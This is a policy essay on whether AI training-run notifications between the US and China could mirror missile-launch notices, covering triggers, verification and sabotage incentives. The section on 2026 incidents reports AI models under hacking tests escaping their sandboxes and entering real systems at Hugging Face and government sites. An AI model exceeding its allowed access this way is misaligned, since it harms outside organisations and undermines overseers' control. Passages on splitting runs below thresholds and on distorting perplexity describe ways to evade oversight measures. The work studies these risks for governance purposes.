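Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) announces a project to find measures that both Beijing and different leaders in Washington might accept. It suggests that agreements covering both AI and nuclear weapons may be easier to reach than other agreements in either field, and expresses doubt that governments can rebuild the Cold War treaty system. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, has proposed a dialogue on AI risks and incidents. Officials in such a dialogue could eventually agree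 to announce certain training runs, but the dialogue itself would not commit anyone to do so.

Britain has proposed a wider agreement. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in a statement his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Incidents can only be disclosed after they happen, but risks could be disclosed beforehand if governments had to report what they or their companies expected a model to be able to do. Negotiators would have to specify who reports to whom and by what date, and experience with the Hague Code suggests that a large group of countries will find it easier to leave such terms vague.

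### Proposals for waiting periods and limits

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed American legislation that would require developers of frontier models to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators into their laboratories. The government could block risky training. A developer that had built a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would let leading companies write the rules for their own industry.

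The plan involves domestic prior notification and does not require the United States to notify China of anything. Developers would have to inform their government before a training run, because it cannot block a run that it learns about only afterwards. Evaluators inside a laboratory would also see a new model before the public did.

The waiting period could still make notice between governments easier by leaving time to send it. A government that told its rival at the start of the wait would give two or three months' warning, longer than the six weeks that the Vienna Document requires before a large exercise. The trigger would also be unusually useful because it comes before a developer puts a powerful model to work on building its successor. A foreign government would otherwise struggle to see this form of internal deployment.

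The most ambitious proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival. The United States and China would lead the treaty's coalition. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1% of the computation in a 100-day run on ten thousand chips. Governments would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to the coalition's technical body before the runs began, and include the training code and an estimate of each run's size. A single modern chip could perform 10²² FLOP in about four months, so the reporting requirement would cover many small projects.

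This is true prior notification, with a trigger, a recipient and required content. It is also part of a draft treaty that would halt the development of more capable models, and the notices would mainly help inspectors confirm that development had stopped. The draft has little chance of adoption soon, because Trump is reluctant to add guardrails that might lose the United States its lead, and Amodei's much milder plan has already met resistance from people close to Trump.

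| Proposal | Who tells whom | About what | When | Prior notification between states? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China incident channel, 2026 | Each government tells the other | Serious AI incidents, not yet defined | Afterwards | No |
| Horowitz and Scharre, 2021 | Armed forces tell each other | Encounters with autonomous vehicles | During and afterwards | No |
| OpenAI and Berkeley workshop, 2023 | Developers and governments tell the public or each other | Model abilities and incidents | At release or afterwards | No |
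| American and Chinese experts, 2026 | Each government tells the other | Incidents with autonomous AI | Afterwards | No |
| Manchester Compact, 2026 | Not settled | Risks and incidents | Not settled | Possible, depending on the terms |
| Amodei, 2026 | American developers tell their own government and evaluators | Risks, test results and planned training | Before the risky step | No, only within one country |
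| Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025 | Governments tell a coalition body | Training runs between two sizes | Before the run | Yes, as part of a ban |

No plan that governments or companies put forward in 2026 closely resembles the 1988 agreement on missile launches. Today's official plans are mostly about accidents. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed notices as part of a ban, much as Western governments proposed theirs as part of general disarmament in 1960. The institute's reporting clause could stand alone, though the institute would see little point in announcing training runs that it thinks nobody should carry out. A government that wanted the clause without the ban would still have to decide which facts about a training run are worth sending to a rival.

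## What an AI notice would have to specify

An agreement on AI notices would have to specify what triggers a notice, how far ahead it is due, which facts it contains, who sends it and how the other side can check it. The 1988 agreement on missile launches settles most of these points in six short articles, partly because everyone can tell when a missile has left the ground. A training run has no such visible moment, so most of the difficulty is in choosing the trigger.

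### A trigger based on computation

Most laws and proposals use the amount of computation. Take an invented run on 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at full speed. Chips spend much of a real run waiting for data, so suppose that they achieve 40% of that speed:

100,000 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

A day has 86,400 seconds, so the run performs about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day. It passes 10²⁶ FLOP on day 29 and reaches about 3.5 × 10²⁶ by day 100.

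| Threshold | Where it appears | When the invented run passes it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, for reporting | After about 4 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | The same draft, for the ban | After about 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | Day 3 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California and New York laws, and the 2023 US order | Day 29 |

If the duty to notify began only when the running total passed 10²⁶ FLOP, the notice would arrive four weeks after the run started. A prior notice therefore has to depend on the planned total. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, already covers a developer that has used "or intends to use" enough computing power, according to the definitions on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. A developer could still plan a run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and extend it later, so an agreement would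 also have to require notice as soon as the plan changes.

The same law requires a yearly review of its definitions. Reviewers must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result (Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*). Those are good standards for an international trigger too. The amount of computation is simple to state and developers can plan it in advance, but outsiders have trouble verifying it.

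### How an important run can escape the threshold

A developer could split the hypothetical run into four runs of 25 days. Each would use about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, below the 10²⁶ threshold, much as three exercises under separate commands fall below the Vienna Document's threshold. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that California prevents this by counting the original training together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes to the model. An agreement between states would need the same rule.

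The developer could also spread a single run over many sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several groups of about 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run. Twenty such groups would match the hypothetical cluster. Spreading the work doesn't change the total, so the developer would still have to announce the run, but a failure to do so would be harder to detect.

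A threshold that counted only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, would miss much of the recent progress even if no developer cheated. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as writing code and the training process rewards successful attempts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in pretraining although almost three years separated them. Nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from later training and the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of general ability began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, at about the time developers turned to these methods.

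Reasoning models also do better when they compute for longer at the time of use. After the hypothetical run ended, its 100,000 chips could run copies of the finished model for the next 100 days, performing up to another 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. None of that computation would count as training, even if the copies did only AI research.

Better methods are an even larger problem for a fixed threshold. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's public methods and public data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, a given level of ability needed about 44 times less computation after six years. By that measure, a developer could eventually match the invented run with about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below even the EU's threshold. Patel and Han used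 at most 10¹⁹ FLOP and fairly easy tests, so the exact factor may not hold for frontier models.

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, often much less. Some of these were among the most capable models in the world at release. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports the disclosure, and *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply in the same forum thread cautions that the very largest models may have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" of the year's models.

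If the United States had promised in 2025 to announce every run above 10²⁶ FLOP, most of Anthropic's 2026 models would therefore have appeared without a notice and without breaking the promise. China would have had no reason to infer anything from a missing notice. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, used only about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The invented cluster could do that much computation in 28 hours.

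Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a legal threshold of 10²⁵. That would cover more runs now, but it would also go out of date. At the pace Patel and Han measured, the threshold would have to fall tenfold about every three and a half years to keep covering models of the same ability. California can revise its number after each yearly review. Two rival governments would find revision much harder, and the OSCE states have not changed their exercise thresholds since 1992.

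### Triggers based on ability

A trigger could instead depend on what the model can do. Epoch AI's index combines the results of many tests into a single score, and Anthropic uses its own version. According to 机器之心, Anthropic published scores of 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its strongest public model, and 186.3 for an unreleased model from November 2026. Governments could require a notice for any model that scored, say, five points above the best one its developer had previously announced.

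A notice based on test scores would cover gains from every source, including reinforcement learning and better data. But a developer cannot measure a model until it exists, so the notice could come before the model is used but not before it is trained. Scores also depend on how the testers set up the model. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models as released to the public. A government checking a score would need to know that it was testing the right model, and neither side would want to expose its model or its tests to the other. Scher and Thiergart add that the science of testing is still at an early stage, so even a secure test might not reveal the ability that matters.

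OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a different measure on 22 November. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. If p is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, then

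loss = average of −ln(p) over the text

perplexity = e^loss

A model that assigned a probability of one half to every correct token would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as though it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower values of both mean better predictions. Pachocki proposed shared limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone.

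Pretraining loss has some advantages as a trigger for notice. It doesn't reach a ceiling as ordinary test scores do, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. It also reflects better training methods, which a FLOP count misses. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham at the evaluation group METR, found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

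Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool that helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

Kaplan's main objection is that loss does not register the gains from reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reproduces the figures for four OpenAI models.

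| Model | Loss on OpenAI's test | Score on Anthropic's version of the index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A duty to announce any model with a loss below 0.89 would have covered GPT-4.5 but not o3, the more capable of the two.

Developers could also make a model's perplexity look worse on purpose. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the deliberately silly example of a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. Whenever a Z came next in the test, p would be zero, so the model's perplexity would be infinite. An auditor would notice that, but there are subtler tricks, such as changing how training ends. According to Kaplan, these tricks cost developers almost nothing because customers do not pay for low perplexity, whereas a developer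 that made its model score badly on ordinary tests would lose sales or have to lie.

Kaplan's last objection is that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, which may produce worse-behaved models. This matters much less for a notice, because a developer that only has to announce its pretraining can carry on with it, so it has less reason to distort the number or change its methods.

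The more serious difficulty for two governments is comparing developers' measurements. OpenAI measures loss on its own code and reports 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic reports 0.237 for Fable 5.2, but on a different test, so the two numbers cannot be compared. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test for companies. American and Chinese developers would need one too, but each side would suspect the other of having trained on the answers. Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit as part of a wider set of rules, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance, but Washington and Beijing have no such third party.

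### Triggers based on use

A developer's first internal use of a model is a definite event, however the model was made, and it comes early enough for a notice to be useful. In early December 2026, Anthropic was already using its most capable model internally but had not released it. As early as August, the company had an internal model with almost the same loss as Fable 5.2.

Negotiators would have to define "use", because developers try out unfinished models throughout training. One workable definition is that use begins when employees or software agents first use the model for anything other than testing it. Satellites could not detect that moment, so the trigger would depend on honest reporting.

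A narrower trigger is the use of a model to build its successor. This step worries people who expect AI to speed up its own development, and Amodei's proposed waiting period would come just before it. Lorica (2026) argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the share of development work done by AI deserves at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing that share, along with how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power.

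It is hard to say when a developer starts using a new model for AI research, because developers already rely on older models for much of their code and a new one takes over gradually. Outsiders could not detect the change from public test results, which, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* observes, cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development. A notice would be easier to define if it covered the first internal use of any new model that beat the developer's previous best on agreed tests. That would include research use without requiring anyone to decide when that use began.

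No single trigger works for both training and use. Planned computation is the only trigger a developer can apply before training starts, while a trigger based on internal use covers the capable models that fall below a FLOP threshold. An agreement could combine a fairly low compute threshold for training with a separate notice before internal use. The low threshold would produce some notices of unremarkable runs, but these would take little effort to send and would give both offices practice.

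### What developers already tell their own governments

A government can pass on only what it knows, and most of the facts about a training run belong to a company.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold, or of learning that it will. For a long, planned run like the hypothetical one, this notice could be due before training starts. The Act applies to models that developers intend to offer in Europe.

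American state laws apply later in a model's life. SB 53 requires developers to publish a report at or before the release of a new frontier model, according to the National Law Review. Large developers must also send California's emergency office regular summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from internal use. These summaries are closer to what a rival would want to know, but they don't include the date of a planned training run. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's law with those of New York and Illinois, which also cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Under SB 53, public bodies may verify companies' claims, the approach named in the title of GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026). A notice based on such checks would deserve more trust than one that only repeated a company's figures.

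The closest American precedent is President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump rescinded on 20 January 2025. It required developers to tell the federal government about current and planned training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, how they protected the resulting models, and how the models performed in safety tests. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and total computing power. The threshold for a cluster was a maximum capacity of 10²⁰ FLOP per second, the same as the invented cluster's.

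If the order had survived, the US government would have had most of the facts it needs for a notice to Beijing. Without it, the European Commission may have a stronger legal claim to know in advance about an American training run than the US federal government does. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to register many services they offer to the public, but the rules don't cover models kept inside a company. The US and China would probably each need a new domestic reporting requirement before they could promise to notify each other.

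### Lead time, content and channel

The 24 hours in the missile agreement are enough because the notice only has to reach the warning crews before the launch. Notice of a training run should arrive before rumours and satellite pictures do, and leave time for a few questions and answers. Thirty days would be practical for a large run, because developers reserve the chips and schedule the work well ahead. On 30 November 2026, for instance, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. If the notice gave a two-week window for the start, the sender would not have to issue a new one whenever equipment arrived late.

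Internal use needs a shorter lead time, perhaps 14 days, because developers often decide on it only after seeing test results. A mandatory waiting period like Amodei's would allow a much longer one.

A notice would have to balance reassuring rivals against protecting secrets. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls for disclosure of the training code, which makes sense for inspectors who enforce a ban, but no government would give a rival the code for its best model. Even the total computation used in training is sensitive. McCandlish disclosed Anthropic's figures partly because outsiders usually overestimate them. If an American notice correctly reported 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a model that Chinese analysts thought had needed five times as much, they might conclude that the notice was false, but if they believed it, they would learn how efficient the developer's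 methods were.

Broad size bands would reduce both problems. A notice that placed a run between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP would reveal little about efficiency. As with a broad range for troop numbers, there would also be little to gain from a small lie.

The later notice, given before internal use, should describe the model's abilities, because before training the developer can only forecast them. The description would have to be general, such as "substantially better than earlier models at finding flaws in software", because detailed test results would reveal to the other side exactly what the model could attack.

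A government office should send the notice, since a message from a company does not commit a state. The developer would report to its own government, which would forward the agreed facts to a counterpart office in the other country. To avoid losing a notice, as happened with Norway's letter in 1995, the receiving office should confirm every message and name someone who can answer questions. The channel for AI incidents could carry these notices too, if both governments staff it permanently and keep routine notices apart from alerts.

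### What a rival could check

Verifying a notice is easier than verifying a ban. The other side need only confirm that the announced activity is plausible, while inspectors verifying a ban on large runs must show that no chip anywhere is taking part in one. But checking notices does not reveal unannounced runs, and finding those is almost as hard as enforcing a ban.

The site is the easiest part of a notice to check from outside. Satellites can photograph a data centre's buildings, cooling equipment and electrical connections. If each chip in the invented cluster needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and its share of the other machinery, the site needs about 140 megawatts, a load that is hard to hide. An analyst who knew the type of chip could use the power supply to estimate the number of chips, and then the most computation the site could perform in 100 days. If a notice claimed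 ten times that amount, the analyst would know it was wrong.

An observer can learn much less from power use about what the chips are doing. A data centre answering questions from millions of customers may look from outside like one training a model. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings could reliably tell the two apart if a state was trying to deceive the observer. A group of 5,000 chips would need only about 7 megawatts, so it would be far less conspicuous than the full cluster. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips. They suggest doing this through inspections with cameras, or with secure electronics on each chip that report roughly where it is.

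Confirming the size of a training run requires access to records. In one method, the operator logs every job so that all the chips' time is accounted for, and inspectors test parts of the log. For a declared training run, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals. The inspectors choose an interval at random, repeat the training from the copy at its start in a data centre that both sides trust, and check whether the result matches the next copy. If it does, the log is probably accurate for that interval.

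The accounts would have to be nearly complete. Over 100 days, the hypothetical cluster provides 240 million chip-hours. If inspectors confirmed 95% of them, the remaining 5% would still be enough for a hidden run of 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than four times the total for DeepSeek-R1. There is also no data centre that the United States and China both trust.

Other methods would reveal less to the inspectors. Operators could restrict the data flowing in and out of a group of chips so that the chips could answer users' questions but not usefully join a larger run. A tamper-resistant processor beside each chip could confirm what the chip was doing without disclosing the code. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips, but they judge most of the methods they reviewed to be years from use. The draft treaty from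 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute relies on physical access. It bans keeping more than 16 advanced chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities, a limit neither government would accept for the sake of a notice.

Claims about internal use are the hardest to verify. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and those evaluators could see when a company starts using a new model. But Beijing would be unlikely to trust them if they answered only to American companies or to Washington. Whistleblowers might expose a false notice, but no government could count on one coming forward.

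### A model notice

An American notice to China of the invented run, sent by 30 January 2027, might read as follows.

> Developer A plans to begin training a general-purpose language model between 1 and 14 March 2027. The work will take place at the coordinates given, at a single site with an electrical capacity of about 140 megawatts. Training will last about 100 days and use between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP, including reinforcement learning and any later training of the same model. The model will not build on an earlier one. We will send a further notice at least 14 days before the developer uses the model internally for any purpose other than testing. The office named below will acknowledge questions within 24 hours.

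In the table, "checkable" means the other government could test the claim to a useful degree without access to the site or the developer's records.

| Field | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Checkable | Few companies can afford such a run, and the owners and users of large sites are usually known |
| Site and electrical capacity | Both | Satellites can confirm them, but they also help anyone planning to spy on the site or damage it |
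| Start and duration | Sensitive | They hint at the release schedule, and power use cannot prove that training has begun |
| Total computation | Both | The site's capacity sets an upper limit, but the true total reveals cost and efficiency |
| Whether the model builds on an earlier one | Sensitive | It reveals part of the developer's method, and only internal records can confirm it |
| Promise of notice before internal use | Sensitive | It commits the developer to revealing a private milestone, and outsiders cannot see whether the developer keeps to it |
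| Contact office and reply time | Checkable | The other side can send a question and see how long the answer takes |

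## Whether AI notices would stabilise or provoke

A missile notice calms its readers because a test is less frightening than an attack. A Chinese official would learn from the model notice above that an American developer was about to train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. This would be bad news to an official who had suspected nothing, though it would relieve one who had suspected something worse.

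### Whether there is a false alarm to prevent

The comparison between AI training runs and missile launches is weakest on timing. A radar crew has minutes to judge a launch, but no foreign government has to respond before a training run ends. Analysts who misjudge a run can correct themselves weeks later. If nobody has to act on a first impression, it is hard to say what danger advance notice would remove.

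In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller presumes that wars do not start by accident and calls the historical evidence for this strong. If he is right, even launch notices guard against something that doesn't happen. But nuclear-armed rivals have existed for less than eighty years and have taken many precautions against accidents, so their record is weak evidence that an accidental war between them is impossible.

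Sarah Kreps, in another of the essays, describes a slower kind of misreading. When a state can't tell whether a rival's new capability is defensive or offensive, it assumes the worst and builds up its own forces, which alarms the rival. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Kreps thinks AI makes it worse because much of the progress is in data, code and private computing clusters, which outsiders can't count the way they count missiles. On this view, the most dangerous period is a long approach to AGI in which each side knows AGI is coming but not how close the other is to it. Kreps would therefore accept faster development if rivals could follow it through published test results and the size of training runs.

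Notice of training runs would fit that list, but it would work differently from a launch notice, which explains a single event. Its value would come from years of reports that gradually corrected each side's estimate of the other, much as the twice-yearly data exchanges under New START did. Kreps also assumes that governments can already observe a good deal of each other's progress, but a notification agreement would have to make that possible.

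### Models that entered outside systems in 2026

A test of a new model's ability to break into computers is a much closer match for a missile test. Developers plan these tests and have good reasons to run them. They often switch off the safeguards used in released models to measure everything the model can do. In 2026 several such tests spread beyond the closed environments meant to contain them.

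On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its network. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company had informed law enforcement but did not know which model had powered the intrusion. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were its own models, which it had been testing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates their first entry into Hugging Face's servers to 11 July, ten days before Hugging Face had an explanation. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Models in training had first reached the internet without permission in late May, but the intrusion took place during testing.

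OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests, with the earliest cases in April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access, and they mostly took the real systems for part of the exercise. The company informed the organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything. A later, larger search raised the count to four cases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. In October Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions, some of them on US government websites. The White House then directed AI companies to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says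 Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

None of these reports describes a clash between governments, but one of OpenAI's models had already entered an Australian government service in June. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, its engineers would have found an intruder working at machine speed and traces leading to American servers, and could reasonably have guessed that the attack was deliberate. According to Csernatoni and Pawlak, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, groups linked to China used Anthropic's Claude against foreign governments and critical infrastructure in 2025, so both countries know that such attacks happen. Xiao (2026), deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that a government could easily mistake an unintended cyber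 action for a hostile one, and might have too little time and information to tell the difference.

AI poses a risk of false alarms, more from testing and use than from training, but it is much less clear that prior notice would prevent them.

A missile notice gives an impact area, but no notice could have named Hugging Face as the likely target, because nobody at OpenAI planned the intrusion. A government could announce only that a developer would test an unreleased model's hacking ability during certain weeks. There are far too many tests to announce each one separately. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs, and six of them, or about one in 23,500, led to the three intrusions. A notice would therefore have to cover a model's whole testing period, and with several developers testing new models through the year, some notice would nearly always be in force. Almost every real attack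 would then also fall within an announced period. In the terms of the Bayesian example, the likelihood ratio would be close to 1, so the notice would give the victim almost no help in distinguishing an accident from an attack. A hostile government could also wait for an announced test and attack under cover of it, as Egypt used its autumn exercise as cover in 1973.

The notice would give the victim someone to ask, but the answer might be wrong. OpenAI connected its models to the break-in only on 20 July. If Beijing had asked on 12 July whether an American developer was responsible, Washington could have consulted OpenAI and replied in good faith that none was. Beijing would then have had reason to doubt the next denial. A more careful office would say it did not know yet and had ordered developers to search their records. Such a search can be fast. Anthropic had been given no reason to search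 earlier, but it started on 23 July and had found all three cases by the next day, although some were three months old.

For accidents of this kind, a duty to search and reply within a day or two would be more useful than advance notice. It would fit the incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September. The cases also show a gap in the internal-use trigger discussed earlier. That trigger leaves out testing, so a model could break out during a test before any notice was due.

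### When the truth is what alarms the rival

Once a government has explained that a missile launch is a test, the other side has little left to worry about, because it already knew the missile existed. But a truthful notice about AI might itself alarm the recipient by revealing a model far stronger than any of its own.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that no great power would wait quietly while a rival sought dominance through AI. The rival would either lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to dictate terms to other states. Because either outcome would threaten their survival, those states would sabotage the project. They might start by spying, then covertly degrade the training, then openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre or its power supply, and use missiles as a last resort. Expecting this,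 no state would make the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and believe it already describes relations between the AI powers.

They favour openness because a government that can tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary data centre can leave the data centre alone. This could support notice, but it could also count against it, because a notice that identified the dangerous project would also show other governments what to target.

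A simple rule shows when each effect is stronger. Suppose that a government sabotages a run whenever the expected gain exceeds the cost:

p × s × L > C

Here p is the government's estimate of the chance that the run is a bid for dominance, s is the chance that sabotage would stop it, L is the loss the government expects if the bid succeeds, and C is the loss it expects from carrying out sabotage, including from retaliation. With invented values of 20 for L, 1 for C and 0.5 for s, sabotage is worthwhile for the government whenever p is above 10%.

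Now suppose that one country's developers carry out 20 large runs a year, and that one of them really is a bid for dominance.

| Rival's suspicion of each run without notices | Runs worth sabotaging without notices | Runs worth sabotaging with truthful notices that the rival believes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | The one bid for dominance |
| 15% | All 20 | The one bid for dominance |

Notices would lead a suspicious rival to attack less and a relaxed one to attack more. Hendrycks and colleagues would not count the sabotage in the first row as a failure, because they think the bid itself is the danger and hope the prospect of sabotage would deter it.

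The table assumes that every notice is truthful. A government bidding for dominance would have a strong reason to describe its run as an ordinary commercial one, so the most provocative truthful notice is also the least likely to be sent. Rivals would understand this, and would place some trust in a notice of a modest run at a known site but very little in a reassuring description of a huge one.

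Critics of the sabotage theory mostly dispute the values that go into such a rule. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) questions whether leaders would order sabotage, because destroying data centres would be a drastic step from present relations between the United States and China, and past sabotage has typically happened in wartime. One exception is the Stuxnet computer worm, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite as covert sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds that deterrence requires a clear line that the other side can monitor, such as a ban on training a model with a certain level of hacking ability. A notice sent before training could only forecast whether the model would cross that line.

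*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that the threat works only if a project's leaders believe it, and that cyberattacks might not do enough damage. Better chips and methods would also weaken the standoff over time. The paper concedes that a race without such a deterrent also raises the risk of escalation.

James Fearon, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks a country would lose much less by falling behind in AI than Hendrycks and colleagues suppose. A country with a well-protected nuclear arsenal can answer coercion with the risk of nuclear war, however capable its opponent's AI is. A rival's lead would be unwelcome but survivable, and the case for striking first would mostly disappear. Mueller agrees that leaders might be wrong to fear AGI, but stresses that they will act on what they believe. Mueller also suggests that China might be content to let the United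 States reach AGI first, then copy the results and put them to better use. A Chinese government with that plan would not want to sabotage an American run, and would use the notice to judge when there would be something new worth stealing.

The danger would also fall on countries behind the leader. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether AGI could tempt states into war both to secure its advantages and to deny them to others. A leading country might attack if it learned from a notice that its rival had nearly caught up. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, observes that great powers facing a threat to their position have sometimes started preventive wars, and Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early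 1960s.

### What a notice gives an attacker

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that arms control usually fails over monitoring. Each side needs to see enough of the other's forces to be sure the other is complying, but what it sees may also show it what to attack and how. An agreement is possible only when each side can safely reveal enough to reassure the other. Coe and Vaynman found this trade-off in the disarmament of Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, in great-power competition before the Second World War, and in the Cold War.

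Under the sabotage rule, a reassuring notice might backfire. Suppose the rival puts the chance of a bid for dominance at 8%, below the 10% threshold for sabotage. A notice then arrives with the exact site and start date. It lowers the rival's estimate to 7%, but it also helps the rival plan, raising the chance that sabotage would succeed from 50% to 80%. The higher success rate lowers the threshold to 6.25%, so sabotage is now worthwhile even though the rival is less suspicious.

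This conflict hardly arises with launch notices. A missile on a test flight will be used up anyway, and the notice does not reveal where the rest of the force is. For a submarine launch, the 1988 agreement lets the sender give the launch area as a quarter of an ocean, which keeps the submarine's location hidden. The conflict is harder to avoid with AI, because a training run stays in one place for months and a data centre cannot move.

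The risk that notices would expose AI projects to sabotage is smaller than it looks. Notices need less intrusive checks than a ban would, and coordinates add little for a government whose satellites have already found the largest data centres. Dates may be more useful to a saboteur. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the outcome of a training run is hard to predict even when nothing goes wrong, so quiet interference is easy to mistake for bad luck. Giving a two-week window instead of an exact start date would not protect a run that lasts for months, because a saboteur could still interfere after it began.

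Reassurance about purpose would be much harder to provide. In the last essay collected by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military uses of AI look alike and are closely entwined, so an inspector who wanted to confirm that a model was civilian would need access to algorithms, training data and plans for its use, which are both commercial and military secrets. The sender can state in a notice that a run is for a commercial product, but the recipient could not test that claim without access the sender would refuse to give.

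Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies agree to make military AI recognisable, for instance by running it on separate hardware or marking it in ways others can verify. That would make a statement such as "this is a civilian system" easier to check. It would help less with the models that frighten people most, because a general model that can find software flaws for a bank can also find them for an army. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that AI systems might one day inspect a site and report only whether it was creating a dangerous new model, though they describe this as speculative.

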